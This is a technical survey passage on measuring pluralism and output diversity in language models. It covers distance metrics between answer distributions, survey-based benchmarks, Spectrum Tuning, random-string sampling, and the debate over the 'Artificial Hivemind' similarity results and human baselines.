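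Steerable pluralism requires that telling a model to answer as a group would brings its answers closer to that group's real answers, rather than just changing them. Suppose 40% of teachers answer "less", 40% "the same" and 20% "more". With no instructions, a model divides 50/30/20, which is fairly close. Told to answer as teachers would, it divides 0/40/60, a large change that takes it much further from the real teachers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore recommend measuring the distance to the group's real answers with and without the instruction, and checking that the instruction reduces it.

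### Distances between distributions

The table compares the population with three models. The first reverses the population's shares, the second picks each option equally often, and the third almost always answers "less".

| Source | Less / same / more (%) | Effective number | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 / 30 / 20 | 2.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed model | 20 / 30 / 50 | 2.80 | 0.30 | 0.066 | 0.60 |
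| Uniform model | 33 / 33 / 33 | 3.00 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| Collapsed model | 95 / 5 / 0 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.154 | 0.65 |

The reversed model has the same entropy as the population, and so the same effective number, although it gives the least popular answer half the time. The uniform model is more diverse than people. A diversity score would therefore reveal a problem only with the collapsed model.

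*Total variation distance* adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

For the reversed model, this is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.30$, which means 30% of the model's answers would have to change for the two distributions to match.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

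$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

Comparing $P$ with $Q$ directly in this way would give an infinite result for the collapsed model, because it never answers "more" and some people do. The average of $P$ and $Q$ gives such answers a nonzero probability, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite. It runs from 0 to 0.693 with natural logarithms and from 0 to 1 with base 2. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes the same result look larger.

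Total variation and Jensen-Shannon treat the options as unordered. *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far along a scale the model's answers would have to move to match people's. With options one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares. After the first two options, people's cumulative shares are 0.5 and 0.8, and the reversed model's are 0.2 and 0.5, so the distance is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60$. This is nearly as large as the collapsed model's distance, because 30% of the reversed model's answers would have to move two steps.

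The order of the answers matters when comparing two more models, one that divides its answers 30/50/20 and another that divides them 30/30/40. Both have a total variation distance of 0.20 from the population, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.20 and 0.40, because the second model shifts answers from "less" all the way to "more". That difference is worth measuring for the homework question but would be meaningless for makes of car, because listing the cars in another order would change the result. Even on an ordered scale, the evaluator has to decide how far apart the steps are and what to do with "don't know".

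A model can omit an answer that people give and still score a small distance from the human distribution. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people's answers split 70/20/10 and a model's split 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani suggest reporting such omissions separately.

A large distance can also come from too few draws. Even if a model matched the homework survey perfectly, ten draws from it would be 0.17 away from the survey on average, which is the uniform model's true distance. With 100 draws, the average falls to about 0.05.

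### Opinion surveys as the reference

Opinion surveys provide the shares of people choosing each answer that distributional pluralism requires, because they have already asked large samples of people multiple-choice questions. Two 2023 benchmarks established this approach. OpinionQA compares models' answers with Americans' answers to Pew Research Center questions. GlobalOpinionQA uses two international surveys, the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. According to Sorensen and colleagues, the models in the GlobalOpinionQA study concentrated their probability on a few options for questions on which people's answers were spread out.

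Researchers still use both. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which tests a way of predicting how opinions divide, uses a processed version of GlobalOpinionQA with 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs, an average of about 14 countries per question.

A model can match the answers of a whole population without matching those of any group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the groups will still predict 50% overall, a perfect score, but its prediction for each group will be off by 0.60.

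The average distance can also be the same whether a model understates or exaggerates the differences between groups. If 80% of one country and 20% of another choose A, a model that predicts 60% and 40% understates the difference and a model that predicts 100% and 0% exaggerates it, but both are 0.20 away from each country's actual share. Wu and Bodhwani point to a 2026 measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, that checks for both errors.

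Survey results are estimates too, and some are rough. For a dataset that wasn't about politics, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked 346 people how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a set of 235, which gives about 38 ratings per book. If half the ratings came from Democrats and 30% of those gave a particular answer, that share would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. A model's estimate could differ from the recorded share by that much and still match the true share among Democrats.

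### Different ways to read a model's distribution

The most direct way to estimate the share of each answer in a model's output is to count the answers in a large sample. For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can instead read the probability that the model assigns to each option letter as the next token, which takes only one pass. A third way is to ask the model to state the percentages.

Meister and colleagues compared the second and third ways with a variant of the first, in which the model writes 30 answers in a row as a string of letters like "ABBBA". Each letter can depend on the earlier ones, so the answers aren't independent draws. They asked five models to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or women, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and their own book survey. The table gives the average total variation distance for three of the models.

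| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

Giving every option an equal share would score 0.363, where lower is better. GPT-4 appears to predict opinion worse than that when evaluated by its token probabilities, but better than people do when asked for percentages. On the two datasets where human volunteers also guessed the percentages, GPT-4 averaged 0.204 and the volunteers averaged 0.250. Meister and colleagues don't find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other political party thinks.

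Much of GPT-4's mismatch with human answers came from putting too much probability on too few answers. Flattening its token probabilities with a temperature adjustment lowered its distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment lowered Llama's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469.

The researchers call the difference between the last two columns the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. The error rose by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 44% for Anthropic's Opus when the models wrote out answers instead of stating percentages. Some of this increase is due to chance, because 30 draws from the true distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average. The calculation doesn't subtract that amount.

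One baseline in the study looks wrong. The study reports a distance of about 0.71 from human answers for a distribution that puts everything on the most common human answer. That distance equals one minus the answer's share, so the most common answer would have to average only 29%. With four options, a distribution whose largest share is 29% can be at most 0.12 from uniform, but the study reports 0.363 for the uniform baseline. Unless many of the questions have well over four options, the two figures can't both be right, so the 0.71 shouldn't be used as a benchmark for collapse.

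*BehaviorBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on nine tasks from behavioural science, this time sampling individual answers and measuring Wasserstein distance. Most general-purpose models again came closer to people when they stated the distribution. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to come closer when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution. Among the other models, those that did well with one method tended to do well with both.

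Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A model that correctly states a 50/30/20 split but answers "less" in every conversation shows all its users one opinion, so its stated percentages don't describe what users see. A researcher who only wants to forecast a survey can use the stated percentages and ignore the samples. Token probabilities describe what users see only if the model answers immediately with an option letter, without reasoning at length first, and the software samples at temperature 1.

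Models may also rely on stereotypes when asked to answer as members of a group. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, 25% of the simulated answers about reading a given book were "very likely" and 13% were "very unlikely". Real Democrats gave those answers 12% and 33% of the time. The models had apparently adopted the stereotype that Democrats are bookish. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the gap.

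### Training a model to match

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of distribution matching and a training method for it. Its Spectrum Suite has more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including opinions, chat preferences, poems of a given form and draws from numerical distributions. Training and test tasks come from separate sources, so a model can't score well by memorizing a survey it was trained on.

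Each training text describes a task and then lists, in random order, many outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description. It has to predict the first output from the description alone, so the best it can do is spread its probability over the possible outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones.

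The usual training loss is lowest when the model's proportions match people's. If people choose answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model predicts $q_i$, the average loss is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$. On the homework question, a model that predicts 50/30/20 has a loss of 1.03, compared with 1.10 for the uniform model and 1.30 for the reversed model. The collapsed model's loss is infinite because one person in five gives an answer to which it assigns zero probability.

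Sorensen and colleagues tested base, conventionally post-trained and spectrum-tuned versions of three models on seven held-out datasets. They computed the probabilities of the valid options and measured their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution. The first four rows are for Gemma 3 12B.

| Test | Base model | Usual post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
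| Interest in books | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 | 0.347 | 0.083 |
| Draws from an urn | 0.071 | 0.185 | 0.021 |
| Average of all three models and seven tests | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in ten of the 21 comparisons, about equally well in ten and worse in one. The paper reports that the usual post-training was worse than the base model on every task, but in its figures Llama 3.1 8B's score on the urn task improved from 0.124 before post-training to 0.086 after it (lower is better).

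The scores overstate the base models' performance because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid options to add up to 1 before measuring the divergence. The base models put only about half their probability on valid options, so a user would often have received something that wasn't an answer. Spectrum-tuned models put over 90% of their probability on valid options.

These figures also can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 roadmap, which reports distances rather than divergences. Post-trained models in the roadmap were mostly 0.4 to 0.57 away from survey respondents, and a distance of 0.52 is a divergence of 0.27. The much lower figures here therefore don't mean that the later models had become twice as good.

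Learning proportions also increased the number of different answers. On 22 tasks where a program could check validity, 100 responses from the spectrum-tuned Gemma contained an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers when the prompt had a description but no examples. Neither of the other versions of Gemma produced more than 6.2. On open-ended chat requests, the tuned model produced more usable variety than the others for NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, but no more than the base model for prompts from Infinity-Chat. Many Infinity-Chat prompts contain specific instructions, such as a word limit, which the tuned model often ignored.

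It isn't clear how far such training carries over to other questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match human answers also matched them on new questions in the same field. How well they did on other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, and some trained models lost some creative ability. A model that matches one set of surveys therefore still needs testing on the questions its users will ask.

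### Coins, dice and random strings

A model may fail to match a survey result because it doesn't know what people think, or because it knows but can't vary its answers to match. To separate these explanations, Meister and colleagues used a biased coin and stated the right proportions in the prompt. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the proportions in the prompt, while written sequences of flips and percentages given as answers were much closer.

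Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tested whole responses. They asked models to flip a fair coin, flip a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, play rock-paper-scissors with equal or unequal odds, and pick one of nine words, choosing the last 36% of the time and each of the others 8% of the time. They ran each test ten times with 100 responses per run. The table gives average Jensen-Shannon divergences in thousandths.

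| Source of the answers | Fair coin | 30/70 coin | Nine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain request | 15.6 | 117.3 | 290.3 |
| GPT-4o, with a random string | 4.4 | 9.6 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plain request | 36.1 | 69.6 | 138.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a random string | 3.0 | 1.5 | 18.1 |
| Random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o's score of 117.3 did not vary between runs and is exactly what a model would get by answering "tails" every time. So GPT-4o apparently answered "tails" for all 1,000 flips of a coin it had been told lands heads 30% of the time. With nine words, always choosing the most likely one would score 300, and GPT-4o scored close to that. It did better on the fair coin, scoring about what a 67/33 split would. The random number generator doesn't score zero either, because 100 draws never match the target perfectly.

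The paper is named after its remedy, an extra instruction to write a random string first and then compute the choice from it. The model often adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, the codes for "k", "7" and "Q" are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which could stand for "rock". For a 30/70 coin, the model could divide by 10 and call heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2.

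This works even when each character is somewhat predictable. Suppose each character's code is odd 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the model simulates a coin flip by checking whether the codes' sum is odd or even. One character gives a 60/40 split, two give 52/48 and three give 50.4/49.6. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version of this result for independent characters, and another for characters that depend on earlier ones. Extra characters don't help if the model uses only the first one, and models with fewer than about eight billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong.

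The instruction improved results in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and test. It also helped DeepSeek-R1 compete with ten rock-paper-scissors programs built to exploit patterns. On NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, it raised the number of distinct answers out of eight from 4.70 to 6.19. Raising the temperature to 1 instead gave fewer distinct answers, 5.57, but slightly higher utility than the random-string instruction, 6.03 against 5.92.

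A random number generator would be simpler for coin flips alone. The results are more useful for interpreting poor scores. Models that understood the proportions did not produce them when asked plainly, so a poor survey score doesn't prove that a model is ignorant of what people think.

### Several views in one response

Coverage can also apply within a single response. If people hold four reasonable views on a question and a response presents three of them, its coverage is 3/4. A response could raise its coverage by listing every imaginable view, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the presented views that people actually hold. If the response adds a fourth view that nobody holds, its validity is also 3/4. The benchmark OvertonBench compares responses with viewpoints gathered from people.

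For yes-or-no questions, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a simpler scheme in which a language model labels each response as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". These labels can show that a response presents two sides, but not whether it omits a third position.

Few researchers have measured Overton pluralism against people's views. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the aims they tested and the people they used as a reference. Of the resulting 38 entries, four concerned Overton pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism. Some think existing assistants already have a degree of Overton pluralism because long conversational responses tend to include several perspectives, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Others train for it directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language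 Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

### Should a model's answers vary as people's do?

Distributional pluralism is easy to justify for a simulated survey, because the survey's purpose is to reproduce the population's answers. Using it for an ordinary assistant needs more justification, and one possible argument follows.

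1. On many questions, reasonable people give different answers.
2. Each user usually sees one response.
3. A model that always gives the commonest answer therefore shows every user the same view.
4. It is bad for everyone to be shown the same view, so a model's responses should vary as people's answers do.

Zhang and colleagues start from something like the first premise. They write that if you ask the next five people you meet for a joke or for the best book of all time, you will probably get five different answers. They think it is reasonable to expect as much variety from a model.

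The premise is plausible for books and jokes, but surveys also record false beliefs. If 20% of a population wrongly thinks that a vaccine causes a disease, a model that matched the population would give that false answer to one user in five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in the roadmap that matching reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest allowing only reasonable answers. If the false answer is the 20% in a 50/30/20 split, removing it and rescaling the rest gives 62.5/37.5. The target then depends on someone's judgment of which opinions count, as well as on what people think.

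The second premise fails when a response contains several views. If a model always explained the cases for less, the same and more homework, everyone would get the same response, but it would present all three views. For contested political questions, this seems better than letting chance decide which side a user hears. It is less useful to someone who wants one name for a horse, or to a program that has to act on the answer. It can also create false balance if the response gives a fringe view as much room as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which would include the population's shares in the response.

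The last step assumes that variety should match human proportions, but this doesn't follow from the other premises. The uniform model also shows users different views, and it gives unpopular ones more exposure. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a tool for public deliberation might deliberately favour neglected arguments. A defender of human proportions could reply that equal shares depend on how someone divides the opinions. Splitting "more homework" into "slightly more" and "much more" would raise the combined share for more homework from a third to a half without anyone changing their mind.

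Matching the population also doesn't give more users an answer they agree with. If a model knows nothing about its users and always answers "less", half of them will see their own view. If it answers in the proportions 50/30/20, only $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$, or 38%, will. Variety helps only users who ask again. After two independent responses, 60% of users will have seen their own view at least once, and after three, 73%. The argument for matching therefore has to rest on the effect on society of everyone hearing the same thing, or on users who want alternatives.

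Matching survey proportions can also make a model inconsistent. A person asked twice for the best car would probably name the same one. Opinion surveys record differences between people, but a model that samples from those proportions each time can give the same user different answers. If three answers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, two responses would differ 62% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is unwelcome where behaviour has to be tightly controlled, as in customer support.

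One reply is to draw a view at random once per user and keep it. Users as a group would see all three views in the right proportions, and each would get consistent advice. An evaluator who sampled repeatedly from one account would find no variety, so the test would need many simulated users. But users might still object that their adviser's opinion was chosen at random. Another reply is to base the answer on reasons specific to the user. Someone who tows a caravan and someone who parks in a narrow street should hear about different cars, and this requires no random draw. This approach, called steerable pluralism, works only when the model knows something relevant about the user.

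Finally, somebody has to choose which population the answers should match. If 80% of a large country and 20% of a small one favour a policy, weighting the countries equally gives a target of 50%, while weighting them by population gives one close to 80%. No survey can determine which weighting is right for an assistant with users in both countries. Sorensen and colleagues raise the question for ChatGPT and leave it open. Wu and Bodhwani separate describing what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs, and require every claim of a match to name its population.

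The choice may matter less for models that are far from every candidate. In the roadmap's measurements, the Jensen-Shannon distance between American and Japanese survey respondents was 0.26, and every model tested was at least 0.33 from both.

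## Choosing what to compare a model's diversity with

Surveys record how people divide over multiple-choice questions, but few such records exist for slogans, stories or advice. For these open requests, evaluators often report only how similar a model's responses are to one another. An average cosine similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers to the same request are. If people's answers also averaged 0.8, the model would be about as varied as people are, but if theirs averaged 0.5, the model's responses would be less than half as far apart as theirs.

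To judge a diversity score, an evaluator needs a *null distribution*, the set of scores the measure would give if the claimed effect were absent. Each of the usual comparisons tests a different claim.

| Reference | What greater similarity than the reference would show |
|---|---|
| Responses to unrelated prompts | The responses are about the same thing |
| Different ideas in answer to the same prompt | Some of the responses repeat an idea |
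| People's answers to the same prompt | The model repeats itself more than people do |
| An earlier version of the model | Later training made the responses more alike |

Unrelated responses are the easiest reference to obtain, but beating them proves little because any writer who stays on topic will do so. Comparison with an earlier version of the model, usually the base model, helps isolate the effect of training, but it can't show whether either version gives a narrower range of answers than people do.

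### The case for an Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues claim that a single model keeps giving similar responses to an open request, and that different models give responses similar to each other's. They use the name "Artificial Hivemind" for both claims. Earlier tests of repetition had mostly used artificial tasks such as picking random numbers, so Jiang and colleagues wanted requests that people had really made.

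The open-ended part of Infinity-Chat comes from 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4 in WildChat. GPT-4o identified 26,070 of them as allowing many good answers. It labelled 58% of these as creative writing and 15% as brainstorming, and a request could have several labels. The similarity tests used 100 requests that people had confirmed were open-ended.

Each model answered every request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The researchers tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They embedded the responses with an OpenAI model and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs in each pool of 50. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of the pools and 0.9 in about 44%. Responses paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

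Min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety, helped only a little. At temperature 2, fewer results were above 0.9, but 81% were still above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8.

Responses from different models were also similar, with an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a line of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success, which is less surprising because the same company makes both.

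Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinctive way of answering.

These results matter to developers who train a new model on the output of several older ones in the hope of getting more variety.

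### Different ideas can also have similar embeddings

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed responses from 43 of these models, provided by the original researchers. They reproduced the low similarity between answers to different prompts, with a median of about 0.11. Such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a length and tone, so they would be more similar than answers to different prompts even if different people had written them.

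The researchers therefore looked for pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. They found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they grouped the responses by their embeddings and compared responses from different groups. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 100 responses per prompt and assigned each to one main idea. The table shows their results beside the min-p results from Jiang and colleagues.

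| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not reported | Almost none |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and same model, min-p sampling | Not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. Cosine similarity ranked a same-idea pair above a different-idea pair only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The averages between different models also look less striking, because the lowest, 0.71, is about the similarity expected between responses with different ideas.

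No single similarity cut-off works for every prompt. The typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another, and it exceeded 0.8 on 11 of the 50 prompts. On those 11, a model could offer a new idea every time and still average above 0.8. On the prompt where it was 0.26, an average of 0.8 would be strong evidence of repetition.

The new reference has weaknesses too. Grouping by embeddings is partly circular, because the same vectors define the ideas and measure their similarity. Either method will also set the reference too high if it divides ideas too finely. For instance, if "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as different ideas, this near-duplicate pair raises the similarity expected of different ideas. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first grouping method gave unusable results, so the researchers switched to one that always makes five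 groups. When they used three or eight groups instead, the median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728. This suggests that the number of groups matters little, but it doesn't show that any of these groupings matches what a reader would call an idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a real effect remains. In the last column of the table, same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different groups, and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas according to Claude. These figures give a rough estimate of how often ideas repeat. Even if every pair that shares an idea scored above 0.8, between 43% and 52% of same-prompt pairs would have to share an idea for 61.2% of them to exceed 0.8, depending on which comparison is used. Ideas would repeat about that often if each model chose at random between only two ideas per prompt.

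This estimate assumes the rows are comparable, which is doubtful. Each same-prompt pair comes from a single model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, whose styles may differ. Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but it comes from the same type of chart as their 79%, which is a share of pools. If the 61.2% is also a share of pools, the ratios of 1.9 and 3.1 compare two different quantities.

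The pools with averages above 0.9 are better evidence of repetition. The typical similarity between different ideas was no higher than about 0.90 on any of the 50 prompts, yet about 44% of the original pools averaged more than that. Many of those pools probably contain the same idea many times, unless a shared style makes one model's different ideas much more similar to each other than different ideas from several models are.

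The count of eight models among the 50 most similar responses also lacks a reference point. If wording were unrelated to which model wrote a response, those 50 would resemble a random draw from the pool of 1,250. Such a draw misses any given model about 12.5% of the time, so it would contain $25 \times 0.875$, or about 21.9, models on average. If the models were completely distinct, the expected count would be one. The observed eight lies between these extremes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it should instead be compared with the number expected from 25 varied sources answering the same prompt, which nobody has measured.

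### Metaphors for time

The best-known example in the Hivemind paper is a plot of 1,250 responses from 25 models to the request for a metaphor about time. Reduced to points on a plane, the responses form a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Such a plot can leave out most of the variation between responses. In the 2,150 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues received, the two dimensions of the plane accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between embeddings.

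Counting clusters in the full embeddings was inconclusive because three methods found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the same responses. Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 read each response, without using embeddings, and record what the response compares time to. They did this for the original responses and for 750 new ones from 15 mostly newer models.

| Responses | Number | Mention a river | Next most common image | Effective number of images |
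|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models, all responses | 750 | 80.5% | Sculptor, 18.4% | 6.23 |
| Newer models, one metaphor only | 617 | 85.1% | Pickpocket, 5.2% | 1.86 |
| Original models, all responses | 2,150 | 90.2% | Thief, 4.5% | 7.11 |

The effective number is 6.23, even though 80.5% of the 750 responses mention a river, because it was calculated from the 1,229 metaphors in the responses rather than from the responses. The 132 responses that list several metaphors are under 18% of the total but supply about half of the metaphors. A river makes up only 49.1% of the metaphors, so the distribution looks much more even than it would if every response counted once.

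Without the lists, the effective number falls to 1.86. Most of the rarer images also disappear, since 26 of the 37 never occur in a response with a single metaphor. Only five of the 15 models wrote lists, and three of them, all Gemini models, did so more than 80% of the time. The effect is stronger in the original responses, where one Qwen model answered with long brainstorming lists. Leaving out its 50 responses lowers the effective number from 7.11 to 2.05.

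As with "Nairobi" and the list of five capitals, some responses give one metaphor and others give several. Dropping the lists discards alternatives that a user would see, while counting every item gives a list of ten metaphors ten times the weight of a single answer. A compromise is to count only the first metaphor in each response. From the published counts, this gives an effective number of about 2.5 for the newer models. An evaluator should at least report whether a high score comes from different users getting different answers or from a few models listing several answers in one response.

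An effective number near 2 does not by itself support the two clusters, because one dominant image with many rare ones can give the same value as two equally common images. The shares show that these responses have one dominant image and many rare ones. Weaving appears in only 3.3% of the original models' responses and is not the second most common image.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore have good reason to reject the two-cluster description, but their correction doesn't make the models look more varied. If there were only two images, both equally common, two random responses would match half the time, whereas among the 617 responses with a single metaphor, two random ones match about 73% of the time. The rare images do matter when asking whether a change of prompt or sampling method could bring them out more often.

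Time is also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other topics, including love, food and nature, before collecting any data. According to Claude's labels, the most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time but only 23% of those about nature. Of the twelve topics, only change had more concentrated responses than time.

These labels all depend on one language model. A separate run of Claude Fable 5, given only the text, agreed with the labels about whether a river was present for all 100 new responses checked and for 98 of 100 original ones. That agreement is convincing for an image as obvious as a river, but it is weaker evidence about whether an ocean and a tide are different ideas, or whether both should be grouped with rivers.

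### The revised paper

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper on 6 October 2026. Some of the changes concern points raised in the critique, but the revision doesn't cite it, so it isn't clear whether they were made in response.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote the sentence saying that the responses "form just two primary clusters". In the revised text, that sentence refers to two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional projection. The revised text also describes the similarity of unrelated responses as a guide to the scale and "not a matched baseline", which largely concedes that the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 doesn't measure repetition.

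The version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote also concluded that more general solutions were needed "at the model training level". They objected that the failure of min-p sampling is not evidence about other ways of changing a model's output, such as rewording the prompt, and that the paper had not tested any change in training. The revision presents training as one part of a broader approach that includes sampling methods.

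The paper still includes the similarity results and the claim of a Hivemind effect. The 15 mostly newer models gave a similar result, with an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across the twelve metaphor topics. The researchers on both sides therefore agree on the measurement but disagree about what it shows.

Neither paper compares the models' responses with people's. This matters especially for the metaphors, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. The models would be reproducing a human habit if four people in five also chose a river, but greatly exaggerating it if only one in five did.

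### Studies with human answers

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, build the human comparison into the score. They measure the average similarity $\kappa_A$ between two responses from a model and the average similarity $\kappa_H$ between two human answers to the same request. Their human-relative diversity ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_A}{1-\kappa_H}$$

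A ratio of 1 means the model's responses are as far apart as people's, and a lower ratio means they are closer together. If a model's responses have an average similarity of 0.8, the ratio is 1 when people's responses also average 0.8, but it falls to 0.67 when people's average 0.7 and to 0.4 when they average 0.5. The researchers first rescale cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect the ratio.

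For the human answers, 87 people each wrote a short story, 109 people gave a total of 3,047 unusual uses for five common objects, and 95 people wrote a total of 659 smartphone slogans. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each produced 50 responses per prompt, object or product at temperature 1. All three models had ratios below 1 on all three kinds of task.

The result also held with measures designed for each task. For stories, the researchers compared plot summaries, which removes much of the effect of wording. For uses of objects, they checked whether two answers belonged to the same concept, and for slogans they compared phrase patterns. Because these measures agree, the gap is less likely to be due to the embedding model.

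Azad and Baten also estimate how much this similarity hurts a person who wants to stand out. If $X$ other people use the same model, the person loses a share $1-e^{-X\Delta}$ of the value of being distinctive, where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the model's average similarity exceeds people's. With $\Delta = 0.05$, the person would lose 63% of that value with 20 other users and over 99% with 100. This estimate is harder to accept than the ratio, which doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions. The formula treats a difference in average similarity as if it were the chance that two ideas collide. It also implies that, with enough users, a model slightly less varied than people is as harmful as one that always gives the same answer.

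Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions on the fitness-product task. Each person and each session gave ten ideas, one at a time, and could see the earlier ones. The people's ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations of industry context, need and product form, while GPT-4o's covered 89.

To find out where this gap arises, the researchers compared only first ideas, which no earlier idea could have influenced. Random groups of ten people covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, compared with 8.7 for groups of ten GPT-4o sessions. Every idea falls into three categories, so ten identical first ideas would cover 3. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 4.2, so its sessions began with ideas from nearly the same categories.

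The gap disappears when one person is compared with one session. Each further idea added an average of 1.02 new categories for both people and GPT-4o. A reader who saw one list from a person and one from GPT-4o would probably not notice any lack of variety, but would notice it after seeing a hundred lists from each.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of models, and found that the models' answers resembled each other more than the people's did. Citing this research, Jiang and colleagues note that models can converge in this way even when their individual answers score highly for creativity. Together with the rope study described earlier, in which model answers reached about 0.40 of human coverage, these results are stronger evidence of a gap between models and people than any similarity threshold. However, the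 studies cover only a few short creative tasks, not the full range of requests in Infinity-Chat.

### What makes a human baseline fair

Deng and colleagues' results depend on whether the baseline is one person or many. A person can't answer the same question ten times independently, because they remember what they have said. The closest human equivalent of a set of samples from a model is one answer from each of many people. That baseline includes the differences in knowledge and experience between those people, and a model with no information about its user has no obvious way to reproduce them.

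Whether this standard is too demanding for a single model depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator should compare one person's list with the list from one session to find out whether a model is less inventive than a person, but many people with many sessions to find out what happens when thousands of people replace their own ideas with those of one model. Deng and colleagues found evidence that differences between people explain much of the gap. When each GPT-4o session had the persona of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician, the sessions covered 208 combinations, the same number as the human participants.

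The choice of people also matters. Jiang and colleagues call the river a Western-centric metaphor, so a baseline of English-speaking crowd workers might contain mostly rivers and make the models look normal. Writers from other traditions might prefer other images. Combining people from many cultures would give a more varied baseline, but part of its variety would come from differences between the groups, so a model could be as varied as any one group and still be less varied than the combined baseline.

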